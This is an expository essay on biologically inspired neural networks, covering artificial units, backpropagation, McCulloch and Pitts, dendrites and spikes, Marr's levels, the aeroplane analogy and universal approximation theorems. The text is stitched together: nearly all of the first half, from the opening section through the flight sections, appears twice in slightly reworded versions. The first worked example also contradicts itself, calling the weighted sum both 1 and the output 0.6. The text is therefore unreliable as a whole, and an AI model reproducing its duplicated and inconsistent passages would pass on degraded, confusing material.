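# Biologically inspired neural networks: when copying the brain helps and when it does not

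## Artificial units, biological neurons and two ways to judge a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many small computing elements. The idea came from the nervous system, and such networks are now used for image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The term "biologically inspired" is usually reserved for networks whose designers have borrowed more from the brain, such as a richer model of the nerve cell, a wiring pattern from a real animal, or a learning rule that living tissue could carry out. Researchers disagree about whether this extra borrowing helps, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they measure success differently without noticing.

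### The unit and how it learns

The computing element goes by several names. "Unit" is the safest, because it keeps the element apart from the neuron, the biological nerve cell. A unit computes

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is a list of incoming numbers, w is a list of weights (one for each input), b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The term w·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. A common choice for f, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun presents in *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, keeps positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

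An artificial unit only adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. With inputs of 2, 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and a bias of −0.4, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the total and the output are both 0.6. If the middle input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.4 and the output is 0.

Several units that take the same inputs with different weights form a layer, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. The nonlinear f keeps a stack of layers from reducing to a single weighted sum. It also lets a large enough network approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation.

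Learning means changing the weights so that the error shrinks. Suppose the unit above should have produced 1 instead of 0.6. The squared error is 0.16, and its slopes, found with calculus, are −1.6, −0.8 and −0.4 for the three weights and −0.8 for the bias. Moving each number a small step against its slope (here 0.05 times the slope) changes the weights to 0.58, −0.96 and 2.02, and the bias to −0.36. The same inputs now produce 0.85, and the squared error drops to about 0.02.

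In a network of many layers, an early weight affects the error only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slope of the error with respect to that weight. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. At each layer, the computer takes the slope of the error with respect to that layer's outputs and multiplies it by the layer's own slopes to get the slopes for the layer's weights and inputs. It then passes the input slopes to the layer before, so one backward sweep covers every weight. LeCun points out that the method works for practically any pattern of connections and any component that is differentiable almost everywhere. An engineer can therefore usually replace the simple unit with a more neuron-like component and train the network the same way.

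### Where the simplification came from

The artificial unit descends from the neuron model in McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), which used symbolic logic to describe nervous activity. The model makes five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active within a short window, regardless of its previous activity and where on the cell those inputs arrive. The only significant delay is at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. Any active inhibitory input prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the network never changes.

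McCulloch and Pitts knew that several of these assumptions were false, most obviously the one that rules out learning. They defended them with equivalence theorems, which show that a net obeying one assumption about neurons can be replaced by a net that obeys a different assumption and gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. The replacement can require many more units. For example, a real neuron is harder to fire for a while after it has fired. To reproduce this with units of fixed threshold, McCulloch and Pitts add loops containing one unit, two units, three units and so on, up to the number of time steps that the effect lasts. An effect lasting ten steps takes 55 extra units to reproduce in a single cell. They also wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." Their work already contains much of the later dispute, both the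 argument that biological details make no difference to what a net can compute and the evidence that leaving them out can require a much larger net.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced learning, giving engineers a trainable unit. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Its units fire when the sum of their excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold, and their influence on later units changes with activity. He kept the design general to avoid the often unknown details of real organisms, but he still judged rival models by their likeness to the brain. He complained that earlier logical models had features with no known counterpart in the nervous system, and he thought that refinement alone would not rescue them.

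### What the formula has no term for

A neuron receives its inputs mostly on dendrites, the branches that extend from the cell. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes how incoming signals set off local voltage changes along these branches before the cell fires or stays silent. Because a branch can transform its inputs nonlinearly, whether the cell fires depends on where signals arrive and which ones arrive together. An artificial unit adds all its inputs into a single sum, so they have no location that could affect the result.

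A biological neuron outputs spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. An artificial unit outputs a number, which can be read as a rate of spiking, but a rate does not record when each spike occurs. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), that timing carries information at the scale of milliseconds, and only a small fraction of neurons are spiking at any moment.

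The chemicals dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine reach large populations of neurons and alter how they respond and learn. Zador and colleagues say these signals control whether learning happens and how much, with different effects in different brain regions. Synapses also change at very different speeds, some within seconds, some after minutes of sustained activity, and some only after hours, once the cell has made new proteins.

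Artificial and biological networks differ most sharply in the information available to each connection as it learns. Backpropagation adjusts each weight using a number that depends on every later layer, whereas a synapse has access only to the activity of the two neurons it joins and any chemical signals that reach it. Because of this locality, neuroscientists such as Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, consider exact backpropagation implausible in the brain.

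### Two standards and three aims

Whether these omissions are defects depends on what the network is for. By the task standard, a network is as good as its performance at the job its makers built it for, taking into account the resources it uses. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) put the engineer's version bluntly in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*: "what works is ultimately all that matters." Writing from DeepMind, an AI company, they urged engineers to study the brain but treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement.

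Under the fidelity standard, a network is better the more closely its parts, wiring or activity match those of a brain. A demanding form of this standard is the NeuroAI Turing Test, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites as a clear statement of the goal of modelling the brain. A model passes only if its behaviour and internal representations are indistinguishable from those of a biological system, allowing for differences between individuals. A pocket calculator fails this test, although it does very well at arithmetic by the task standard.

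People apply these standards with three aims: building capable systems, explaining the brain, and building energy-efficient hardware. Suppose a network that communicates by spikes classifies images slightly less accurately than a conventional one but uses a tenth of the energy. Someone who wants the most accurate classifier would prefer the conventional network, while someone designing a battery-powered sensor might prefer the spiking one. A neuroscientist would learn little from either number, because they want to know whether the network works the way the visual system does.

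Fidelity is part of the goal only when the aim is to explain the brain. For the other two aims, it is at most a means, to be judged against the alternatives. Hassabis and colleagues made this distinction when they set their programme apart from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail, and from neuromorphic computing, which builds chips modelled on neurons. Zador and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in 2025, pursue all three aims in one programme. That is legitimate, but it makes it easy to mistake success at one aim for support for the others.

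Even an explanation of the brain need not include every biological detail. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain which procedures a brain could use from details that merely serve whatever procedure is running. They compare this to a computer, where finite memory limits which programs can run, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but does not limit the choice of program. They count ion channels, spikes and dendrites among the details that matter less, and point to successful models of the cerebellum, of dopamine and of the sense of direction that have no dendrites or spike timing. Their account relies heavily on two constraints, that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. When these are added to an ordinary network, its units often come to respond as single neurons do. They also say that their thesis is a long way from proven, and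 most of their evidence comes from brain areas concerned with memory and planning, where the task is easier to specify than it is in vision.

### Marr's levels, and where a borrowing can take place

The usual way to sort such details is by the three levels that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. Marr (1982) explains them with a cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules we expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, are the rules of addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way the numbers are written, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same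 procedure as the wires and transistors in the register.

An engineer can borrow from the brain at any of these levels. DeepMind's game-playing program DQN stored some of its past experiences and trained on them again later. Hassabis and colleagues trace this idea to theories of how the hippocampus, a brain structure that learns single episodes quickly, works with the slower-learning cortex. The problem of learning from new experience without destabilising what was already learned belongs to Marr's top level, and the method of storing and replaying experiences belongs to the middle level. The cells of the hippocampus belong to the bottom level, and DeepMind did not copy them. Hassabis and colleagues recommend borrowing from the upper two levels. A neuromorphic chip designer also borrows from the bottom level, because a chip's energy use depends on its material.

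Marr described his three levels of analysis as "coupled, but only loosely". He and Poggio had earlier counted four, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976). In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Pillow (2024) objects that separating the levels suits digital computers but not brains or deep learning, where a network's connections and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. He adds that Marr's programme for vision, which began from the top level, led to dead ends and was overtaken by networks trained on large datasets.

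Pillow's objection applies to exactly the features in dispute, such as dendrites. If a nonlinear branch is only the way living tissue performs sums that a few extra units could perform as well, it is material, and an engineer can ignore it. If it changes what a network learns easily from limited data, it is part of the procedure. Marr's scheme helps frame this question but is not enough to settle it. Marr himself allowed that materials favour some procedures over others: wires are easy to add in a brain, where they grow individually in three dimensions, so a brain can have some ten thousand connections per neuron, while conventional chips have nothing like that ratio.

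### The case for each side

The case against copying the brain starts from the fact that a neuron has to be a living cell as well as a signalling device. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that a neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after a spike because it must move millions of ions across its membrane, while transistors can switch at 800 gigahertz. So we can't infer the limits of computing from those of cells. Enough simple units can also compute whatever a complicated neuron computes, so engineers may as well use a larger number of whichever units run fastest on existing hardware.

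The case for copying the brain starts from the difficulty of finding a design that works. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs for general intelligence is vast and probably contains almost none that work, and that the human brain was the only proof that any do. Evolution has already done some of the searching. Simple units could do the same job in principle, but that does not establish how many units, how much data or how much electricity they would need. Zador and colleagues add that AI is weakest where brains are strong, which is in handling the physical world, continuing to learn after training, and using little energy and data. They think scaling up present designs is unlikely to close these gaps.

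The gaps are a good reason to look at brains, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular biological mechanism would close them, since a machine may gain the same ability in another way. When the neuroscientist Idan Segev called for replacing every unit with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron, Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage.

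### What the comparison with flight settles

Both sides use aeroplanes as an analogy. LeCun argues that we should take inspiration from the brain but look for the underlying principles, rather than copy it as the French engineer Clément Ader copied the bat in the 1890s. Aeroplanes, he points out, have neither feathers nor flapping wings. Marr had used birds to make a point about explanation, that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. The LessWrong post *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* uses the comparison to stress similarity instead. An aeroplane, unlike a blimp, shares with a bird the thing that matters most, a wing that produces lift. On this view, what artificial networks and brains share is the network, and the differences between them matter less.

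The history of aircraft is more complicated than either use of it suggests. *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, lists many bird features that held designers back. Flapping machines did not work. Early aircraft often had no vertical tail, because birds have none, although a rigid aeroplane needs one. Thin wings with a hollow underside, like a bird's, were reasonably efficient at low speeds but had no room for a strong internal beam. They therefore needed external bracing, which made the biplane the dominant design of the First World War.

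Control in roll developed differently. Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wrights built wings that twisted, and the method worked reasonably well as long as wings were thin and flexible. The aileron, a hinged flap, later replaced it. *Invention & Technology* counts this as a rejection of the bird model, which seems to me right only about the material, because an aileron still banks the aircraft by giving one wing more lift than the other, as the buzzard does.

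## Artificial units, biological neurons and two ways to judge a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many small computing elements. The idea came from the nervous system, and such networks now run image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. "Biologically inspired" usually refers only to networks designed to resemble the brain more closely, for example through a more detailed model of the nerve cell, a wiring pattern from a real animal, or a learning rule that living tissue could carry out. Researchers disagree about whether this closer resemblance helps, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they measure success differently without noticing.

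### The unit and how it learns

The computing element goes by several names. "Unit" is the safest, because it keeps the element apart from the neuron, the biological nerve cell. A unit computes

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is a list of incoming numbers, w is a list of weights (one for each input), b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The term w·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. A common choice for f, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun presents in *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, keeps positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

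A unit only adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. For example, with inputs of 2, 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A bias of −0.4 brings this down to 0.6, which is the output. If the middle input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.4 and the output is 0.

Several units that take the same inputs with different weights form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The function f must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A large enough network with a nonlinear f can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation.

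Learning means changing the weights so that the error shrinks. If the unit above should have produced 1 instead of 0.6, the squared error is 0.16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight (−1.6, −0.8 and −0.4) and the bias (−0.8). Moving each number against its slope by a small step, here 0.05 times the slope, changes the weights to 0.58, −0.96 and 2.02, and the bias to −0.36. The same inputs now give 0.85, which reduces the squared error to about 0.02.

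In a network of many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slope of the error with respect to each weight. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards. At each layer, the computer takes the slope of the error with respect to that layer's outputs and multiplies it by the layer's own slopes to get the slopes for the layer's weights and inputs. It then passes the input slopes to the layer before, so one backward sweep covers every weight. LeCun points out that the method works for practically any pattern of connections and any component that is differentiable almost everywhere. An engineer can therefore usually put in a more neuron-like component and train the network the same way.

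### Where the simplification came from

The artificial unit descends from a model that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) to describe nervous activity in symbolic logic. They made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active within a short window, regardless of its previous activity and where on the cell those inputs arrive. The only significant delay is at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. Any active inhibitory input completely blocks firing. The structure of the net never changes.

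McCulloch and Pitts knew that several of these assumptions were false, most obviously the one that rules out learning. They defended them with theorems showing that, for any net that obeys one assumption about neurons, one can build another that obeys a different assumption and gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. The substitute net may need many more units. For example, a real neuron is harder to fire for a while after it has fired. To reproduce this with units of fixed threshold, McCulloch and Pitts add loops containing one unit, two units, three units and so on, up to the number of time steps that the effect lasts. If it lasts ten steps, reproducing this one property of one cell takes 55 extra units. They did not claim that real neurons work this way, writing that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." Much of the later dispute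 is already in their paper, which argues that the details make no difference to what a net can compute but also shows that leaving them out can require many more units.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced learning by giving engineers a trainable unit. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Its units fire when the sum of their excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold, and their influence on later units changes with activity. Rosenblatt deliberately kept the design general to avoid getting caught up in the details of real organisms, which were often unknown. Yet he still judged earlier logical models by their likeness to the brain, complaining that they had features with no known counterpart in the nervous system, and he thought refinement alone could not fix them.

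### What the formula has no term for

A neuron receives its inputs mostly on dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes how incoming signals set off local voltage changes along these branches before the cell fires or stays silent. Because a branch can transform its inputs nonlinearly, whether the neuron fires depends on where signals arrive and which ones arrive together. An artificial unit combines its inputs in a single sum, and those inputs have no location.

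A neuron's output is a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse. An artificial unit outputs a number, which can be read as a rate of spiking, but a rate does not record when each spike occurs. According to Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, spike timing carries information at the scale of milliseconds, and only a small fraction of neurons are spiking at any moment.

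Chemical signals such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine also reach large populations of cells and alter how they respond and learn. Zador and colleagues describe these signals as controlling whether and how much learning happens, with different effects in different brain regions. Some synapses change within seconds, some after minutes of sustained activity, and some only after hours, once the cell has made new proteins.

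Artificial units and biological neurons differ most sharply in the information available for changing a connection. Backpropagation adjusts each weight using a number that depends on every later layer, while a synapse has only the activity of the two neurons it joins and whatever chemical signals reach it. Because of this locality, neuroscientists such as Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, consider exact backpropagation implausible in the brain.

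### Two standards and three aims

Whether these omissions are defects depends on what the network is for. The task standard measures how well a network does the job it was built for, taking into account the resources it needs. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) put the engineer's version bluntly in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*: "what works is ultimately all that matters." Their article, written from the AI company DeepMind, urges engineers to study the brain, but they treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement.

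The fidelity standard measures a network by how closely its parts, wiring or activity match those of a brain. The NeuroAI Turing Test is a demanding form of this standard, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites it as a clear statement of the goal of modelling the brain. To pass, a model's behaviour and internal representations must be indistinguishable from those of a biological system, allowing for ordinary differences between individuals. A pocket calculator fails this test, although it does very well at arithmetic by the task standard.

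People apply these standards with three aims: building capable systems, explaining the brain, and building energy-efficient hardware. Suppose a network that communicates by spikes classifies images slightly less accurately than a conventional one but uses a tenth of the energy. The spikes are a drawback for someone who wants the most accurate classifier, but they may be a good choice for someone designing a battery-powered sensor. A neuroscientist can conclude little from either result, because the question is whether the network works the way the visual system does.

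Fidelity to the brain is part of the goal only when the aim is to explain the brain. When the aim is to build capable systems or efficient hardware, fidelity is at most a means, to be judged against the alternatives. Hassabis and colleagues made this distinction when they set their programme apart from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail, and from neuromorphic computing, which builds chips modelled on neurons. Zador and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in 2025, pursue all three aims in one programme. This is legitimate, but readers can easily take success at one aim as support for the others.

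Even an explanation of the brain need not include every biological detail. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain which procedures a brain could use from details that merely serve whatever procedure is running. They compare this to a computer, where finite memory limits which programs can run, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but does not limit the choice of program. They point to successful models of the cerebellum, dopamine and the sense of direction that leave out dendrites and spike timing. Their account relies heavily on two constraints, that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. When these are added to an ordinary network, its units often come to respond as single neurons do. They list ion channels, spikes and dendrites among the details that matter less. They also say that the thesis is a long way from proven, and most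 of their evidence comes from brain areas concerned with memory and planning, where the task is easier to specify than it is in vision.

### Marr's levels, and where a borrowing can take place

The usual way to sort such details is by the three levels of the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, explains them with a cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) are the rules of addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way of writing the numbers it works on, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the wires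 and transistors in the register.

An engineer can borrow from the brain at any of these levels. DeepMind's game-playing program DQN stored some of its past experiences and trained on them again later. Hassabis and colleagues trace this idea to theories of how the hippocampus, a brain structure that learns single episodes quickly, works with the slower-learning cortex. The problem of learning from new experience without destabilising existing knowledge belongs to Marr's top level, and storing and replaying experiences belongs to the middle level. The cells of the hippocampus belong to the bottom level, which DeepMind did not need to copy. Hassabis and colleagues recommend borrowing from the upper two levels. A neuromorphic chip designer also borrows from the bottom level, because energy use depends on the material.

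Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four of them, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976). Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework for neuroscience*, objects that separating the levels suits digital computers but not brains or deep learning, where a network's connections and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. He adds that Marr's own programme for vision, which began from the top level, led to dead ends, and that networks trained on large datasets overtook it.

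The objection applies to the very features in dispute, such as dendrites. If a nonlinear branch only performs sums that a few extra units could perform as well, it is material, and an engineer can ignore it, but if it changes what a network learns easily from limited data, it is part of the procedure. Marr's scheme lets us pose this question but not answer it. Marr himself allowed that materials favour some procedures over others. For example, wires in a brain grow individually in three dimensions, which makes some ten thousand connections per neuron practical, whereas the ratio in conventional chips is far lower.

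### The case for each side

The case against copying the brain starts from the fact that a neuron has to be a living cell as well as a signalling device. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that a neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after a spike, because it must move millions of ions across its membrane, while transistors can switch at 800 gigahertz. The limits of cells should therefore not be taken as the limits of computing. And since enough simple units can approximate whatever a complicated neuron computes, engineers may as well use a larger number of whichever units existing hardware runs fastest.

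The case for copying the brain starts with the difficulty of finding a design that works. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs for general intelligence is vast and probably almost empty, and that the human brain was the only proof that any design works. Evolution has already done some of the searching. Simple units could do the same job in principle, but this does not establish how many units, or how much data and electricity, the job would take. Zador and colleagues add that AI is weakest where brains are strong, namely in handling the physical world, learning continually after training, and using energy and data efficiently. They think scaling up present designs is unlikely to close these gaps.

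The gaps are a good reason to look at brains, but much weaker evidence that a particular biological mechanism would close them, since a machine may gain the same ability in another way. When the neuroscientist Idan Segev called for replacing every unit with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron, Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage.

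### What the comparison with flight settles

Both sides of the debate over copying the brain use flight as an analogy. LeCun argues that engineers should take inspiration from the brain but find the underlying principles, rather than copy it as the French inventor Clément Ader copied the bat in the 1890s. He points out that aeroplanes have neither feathers nor flapping wings. Marr had used birds to argue that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. The LessWrong post *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* stresses the similarity instead. An aeroplane, unlike a blimp, shares with a bird the thing that matters most, a wing that produces lift. On this view, artificial networks and brains share the network, and their differences are inessential.

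The history of aircraft is more complicated than either use of it suggests. *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, lists many bird features that held designers back. Flapping machines did not work. Many early aircraft had no vertical tail because birds have none, but a rigid aeroplane needs one. Thin wings with a hollow underside, like a bird's, were reasonably efficient at low speeds but had no room for a strong internal beam. They therefore needed external bracing, which made the biplane the dominant design of the First World War.

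In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wrights built wings that twisted to control roll, and the method worked reasonably well as long as wings were thin and flexible. The aileron, a hinged flap, later replaced it. *Invention & Technology* counts this as a rejection of the bird model, but the aileron replaced only the flexible wing. It still banks the aircraft by giving one wing more lift than the other, as the buzzard does.

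Whether a feature helped also depended on the rest of the aircraft. Twisting wings suited slow, light aircraft but were useless on fast ones. Designers could eventually tell principles from details because they had aerodynamics and could measure wings in wind tunnels. In 2016 LeCun asked, "What is the equivalent of aerodynamics for understanding intelligence?" Nobody has yet produced a theory that serves the same purpose for intelligence. The closest equivalent to a wind tunnel test is a comparison with a matched control, a second network with the same size, data, computation and tuning but without the biological feature being tested.

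## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The case against copying the brain relies on universal approximation. Mathematicians proved the core result between 1989 and 1993, but it is much less clear how far it supports conclusions about brains.

### The theorem

A hidden layer is a layer of units between the inputs and the output. A network with one hidden layer of N units, followed by a weighted sum, computes

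G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

where σ is the nonlinear function that every unit applies and a₁ to a_N are the output weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed σ to be any continuous "sigmoidal" function, meaning one that approaches 0 for very negative totals and 1 for very positive ones. Take any continuous function f of inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Cybenko proved that some network G satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every such input. The order of the choices matters here. Someone fixes f and ε first and only then looks for N, with no ceiling on N or on the size of the weights.

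In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved the same result for any σ that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it jumps. This includes the all-or-nothing units of McCulloch and Pitts. They also showed that a network can approximate target functions that jump, except on a set of inputs whose probability can be made as small as one likes.

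Neither result covers the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice of σ that turns negative totals into zero and grows without limit instead of levelling off at 1. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial, provided σ is reasonably well behaved (it may have jumps, but not too many).

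A polynomial activation function fails because it limits the degree of the network's output. If σ(z) = z², every unit outputs a polynomial of degree at most two in the inputs, and so does every weighted sum of units, so adding units cannot produce x³. A smooth σ that is not a polynomial works because the network can use it to approximate polynomials of any degree. Subtracting the outputs of two units with almost the same input weight w, then dividing by the difference in weight, gives approximately the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w, which is x·σ′(wx + b). At w = 0 this is x times a constant. Repeating the process with more units gives constant multiples of x², x³ and so on. The bias b can be chosen to make each constant nonzero, because every derivative of a smooth function that is not a polynomial is nonzero at some point. The network can therefore approximate any polynomial,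 and Weierstrass showed in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval. Leshno and colleagues later extended the argument to activation functions that are not smooth and to networks with many inputs.

Leshno and colleagues also drew attention to the bias b. Without it, units that compute sin(w·x) can produce only functions that change sign when x does, so they cannot produce a cosine. Leshno and colleagues found it intriguing that most neurons, too, fire only above a threshold. The resemblance means little, since they also report that units that compute eˣ don't need a bias.

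### Building a function out of steps

Cybenko assumes that the networks cannot approximate some function and derives a contradiction, so his proof does not show how to construct a network. For functions of one input, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives a cruder construction that produces a network and specifies how many units it has.

A threshold unit with one input outputs 0 up to some point and 1 from there on, so its graph is a step. Suppose we want to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1, to within 0.1. The slope of x² never exceeds 2 on this interval, so the function changes by at most 0.1 whenever x changes by 0.05. Place 20 steps at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, and give each one an output weight equal to the amount by which x² has risen since the previous step. At x = 0.52, the steps up to 0.50 are on and their weights add up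 to 0.50² = 0.25, which is within 0.1 of the true value, 0.2704. In general, approximating a function on this interval to within ε takes at most M/ε units, rounded up, if its slope never exceeds M.

Other units can make steps too. Multiplying the input weight of a sigmoidal unit by a thousand makes its S-shaped curve almost vertical. The difference between two relu units, relu(kx) − relu(kx − 1), rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/k and then stays flat.

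Bumps are more convenient than steps when there are several inputs. A step up at 0.4 minus a step up at 0.6 is a bump between the two. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, adds a bump of height h along the first input to a bump of height h along the second. The sum is a tower of height 2h where they cross, surrounded by a cross-shaped plateau of height h. A unit in a second hidden layer with its threshold at 3h/2 removes the plateau and keeps the tower. Enough thin towers, each with its own weight, can approximate any continuous surface, as a bar chart approximates a curve. This version needs two hidden layers where Cybenko needed one, but it makes it clear that the network is in effect a lookup table.

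### XOR

The smallest example of what a hidden layer adds is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single threshold unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least zero. To get XOR right it would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

- b < 0, because the inputs (0, 0) must give 0
- w₁ + b ≥ 0, because (1, 0) must give 1
- w₂ + b ≥ 0, because (0, 1) must give 1
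- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, because (1, 1) must give 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is at least −b, which is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will do. Two relu units and a weighted sum are enough, with the formula relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁ | x₂ | relu(x₁ + x₂) | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
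| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

One unit could do the job alone if its σ were more elaborate, such as a function equal to 1 for totals between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. An engineer can use either one elaborate unit or two plain ones, and here the plain ones require very little computation. The argument against copying neurons is that engineers can always replace elaborate units with plain ones in this way.

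### From functions to neurons

A neuron is harder to replace than XOR because its output depends on when its inputs arrived as well as on what they were. The argument from universality therefore needs more than Cybenko's theorem. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- A neuron turns the history of its inputs, which stay within some bounded range, into an output, and it follows the same rule at all times.
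- The neuron's memory fades. If two input histories have been nearly the same over the recent past, the outputs now are nearly the same, however different the histories were long ago.
- Simple units with delays or loops can approximate any rule of this kind as closely as desired.
- If we replace every neuron by such a subnetwork and keep the wiring between them, the whole behaves approximately as the original did.

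Boyd and Chua (1985) introduced the idea of fading memory in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*. They used it as a condition to prove approximation results that hold for all time, whereas earlier results held only over a limited stretch of time.

Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018) proved the third premise in *Echo state networks are universal* for a type of recurrent network, in which units feed their outputs back into each other and a weighted sum reads out the result. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, strengthened the theorem so that the substitute has a fading memory too. Their proof splits the permitted error ε into three equal parts. Because the memory fades, they can ignore everything older than some number of time steps K and add an error of less than ε/3. The result then depends continuously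 on only the last K + 1 inputs, so by the ordinary theorem a network can approximate it to within another ε/3. To keep those inputs available, Gonon and Ortega add a delay line, a chain of K groups of units in which each group copies what the group before it held one step earlier. Copying errors grow along the chain, but with enough units in each group their total effect stays below the last ε/3. Hanson and Raginsky, in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*, proved a similar result for networks without loops.

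The premises about real neurons are more doubtful. Boyd and Chua remarked in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985) that fading memory covers a very wide class of circuits but excludes those with "truly nonlinear behavior". A switch that stays where it was last set is one example, since its memory never fades. A neuron with two stable states would be another, and so would one whose synapses have changed through learning. Lasting memory in the brain as a whole is compatible with fading memory in each neuron, because components that forget can hold a memory when connected in a loop. A computer, for example, stores a bit in two gates that keep each other on or off. Lasting changes inside a neuron do violate the fading-memory premise, so the argument has to treat them as part of the state of a dynamical system, which needs a different theorem.

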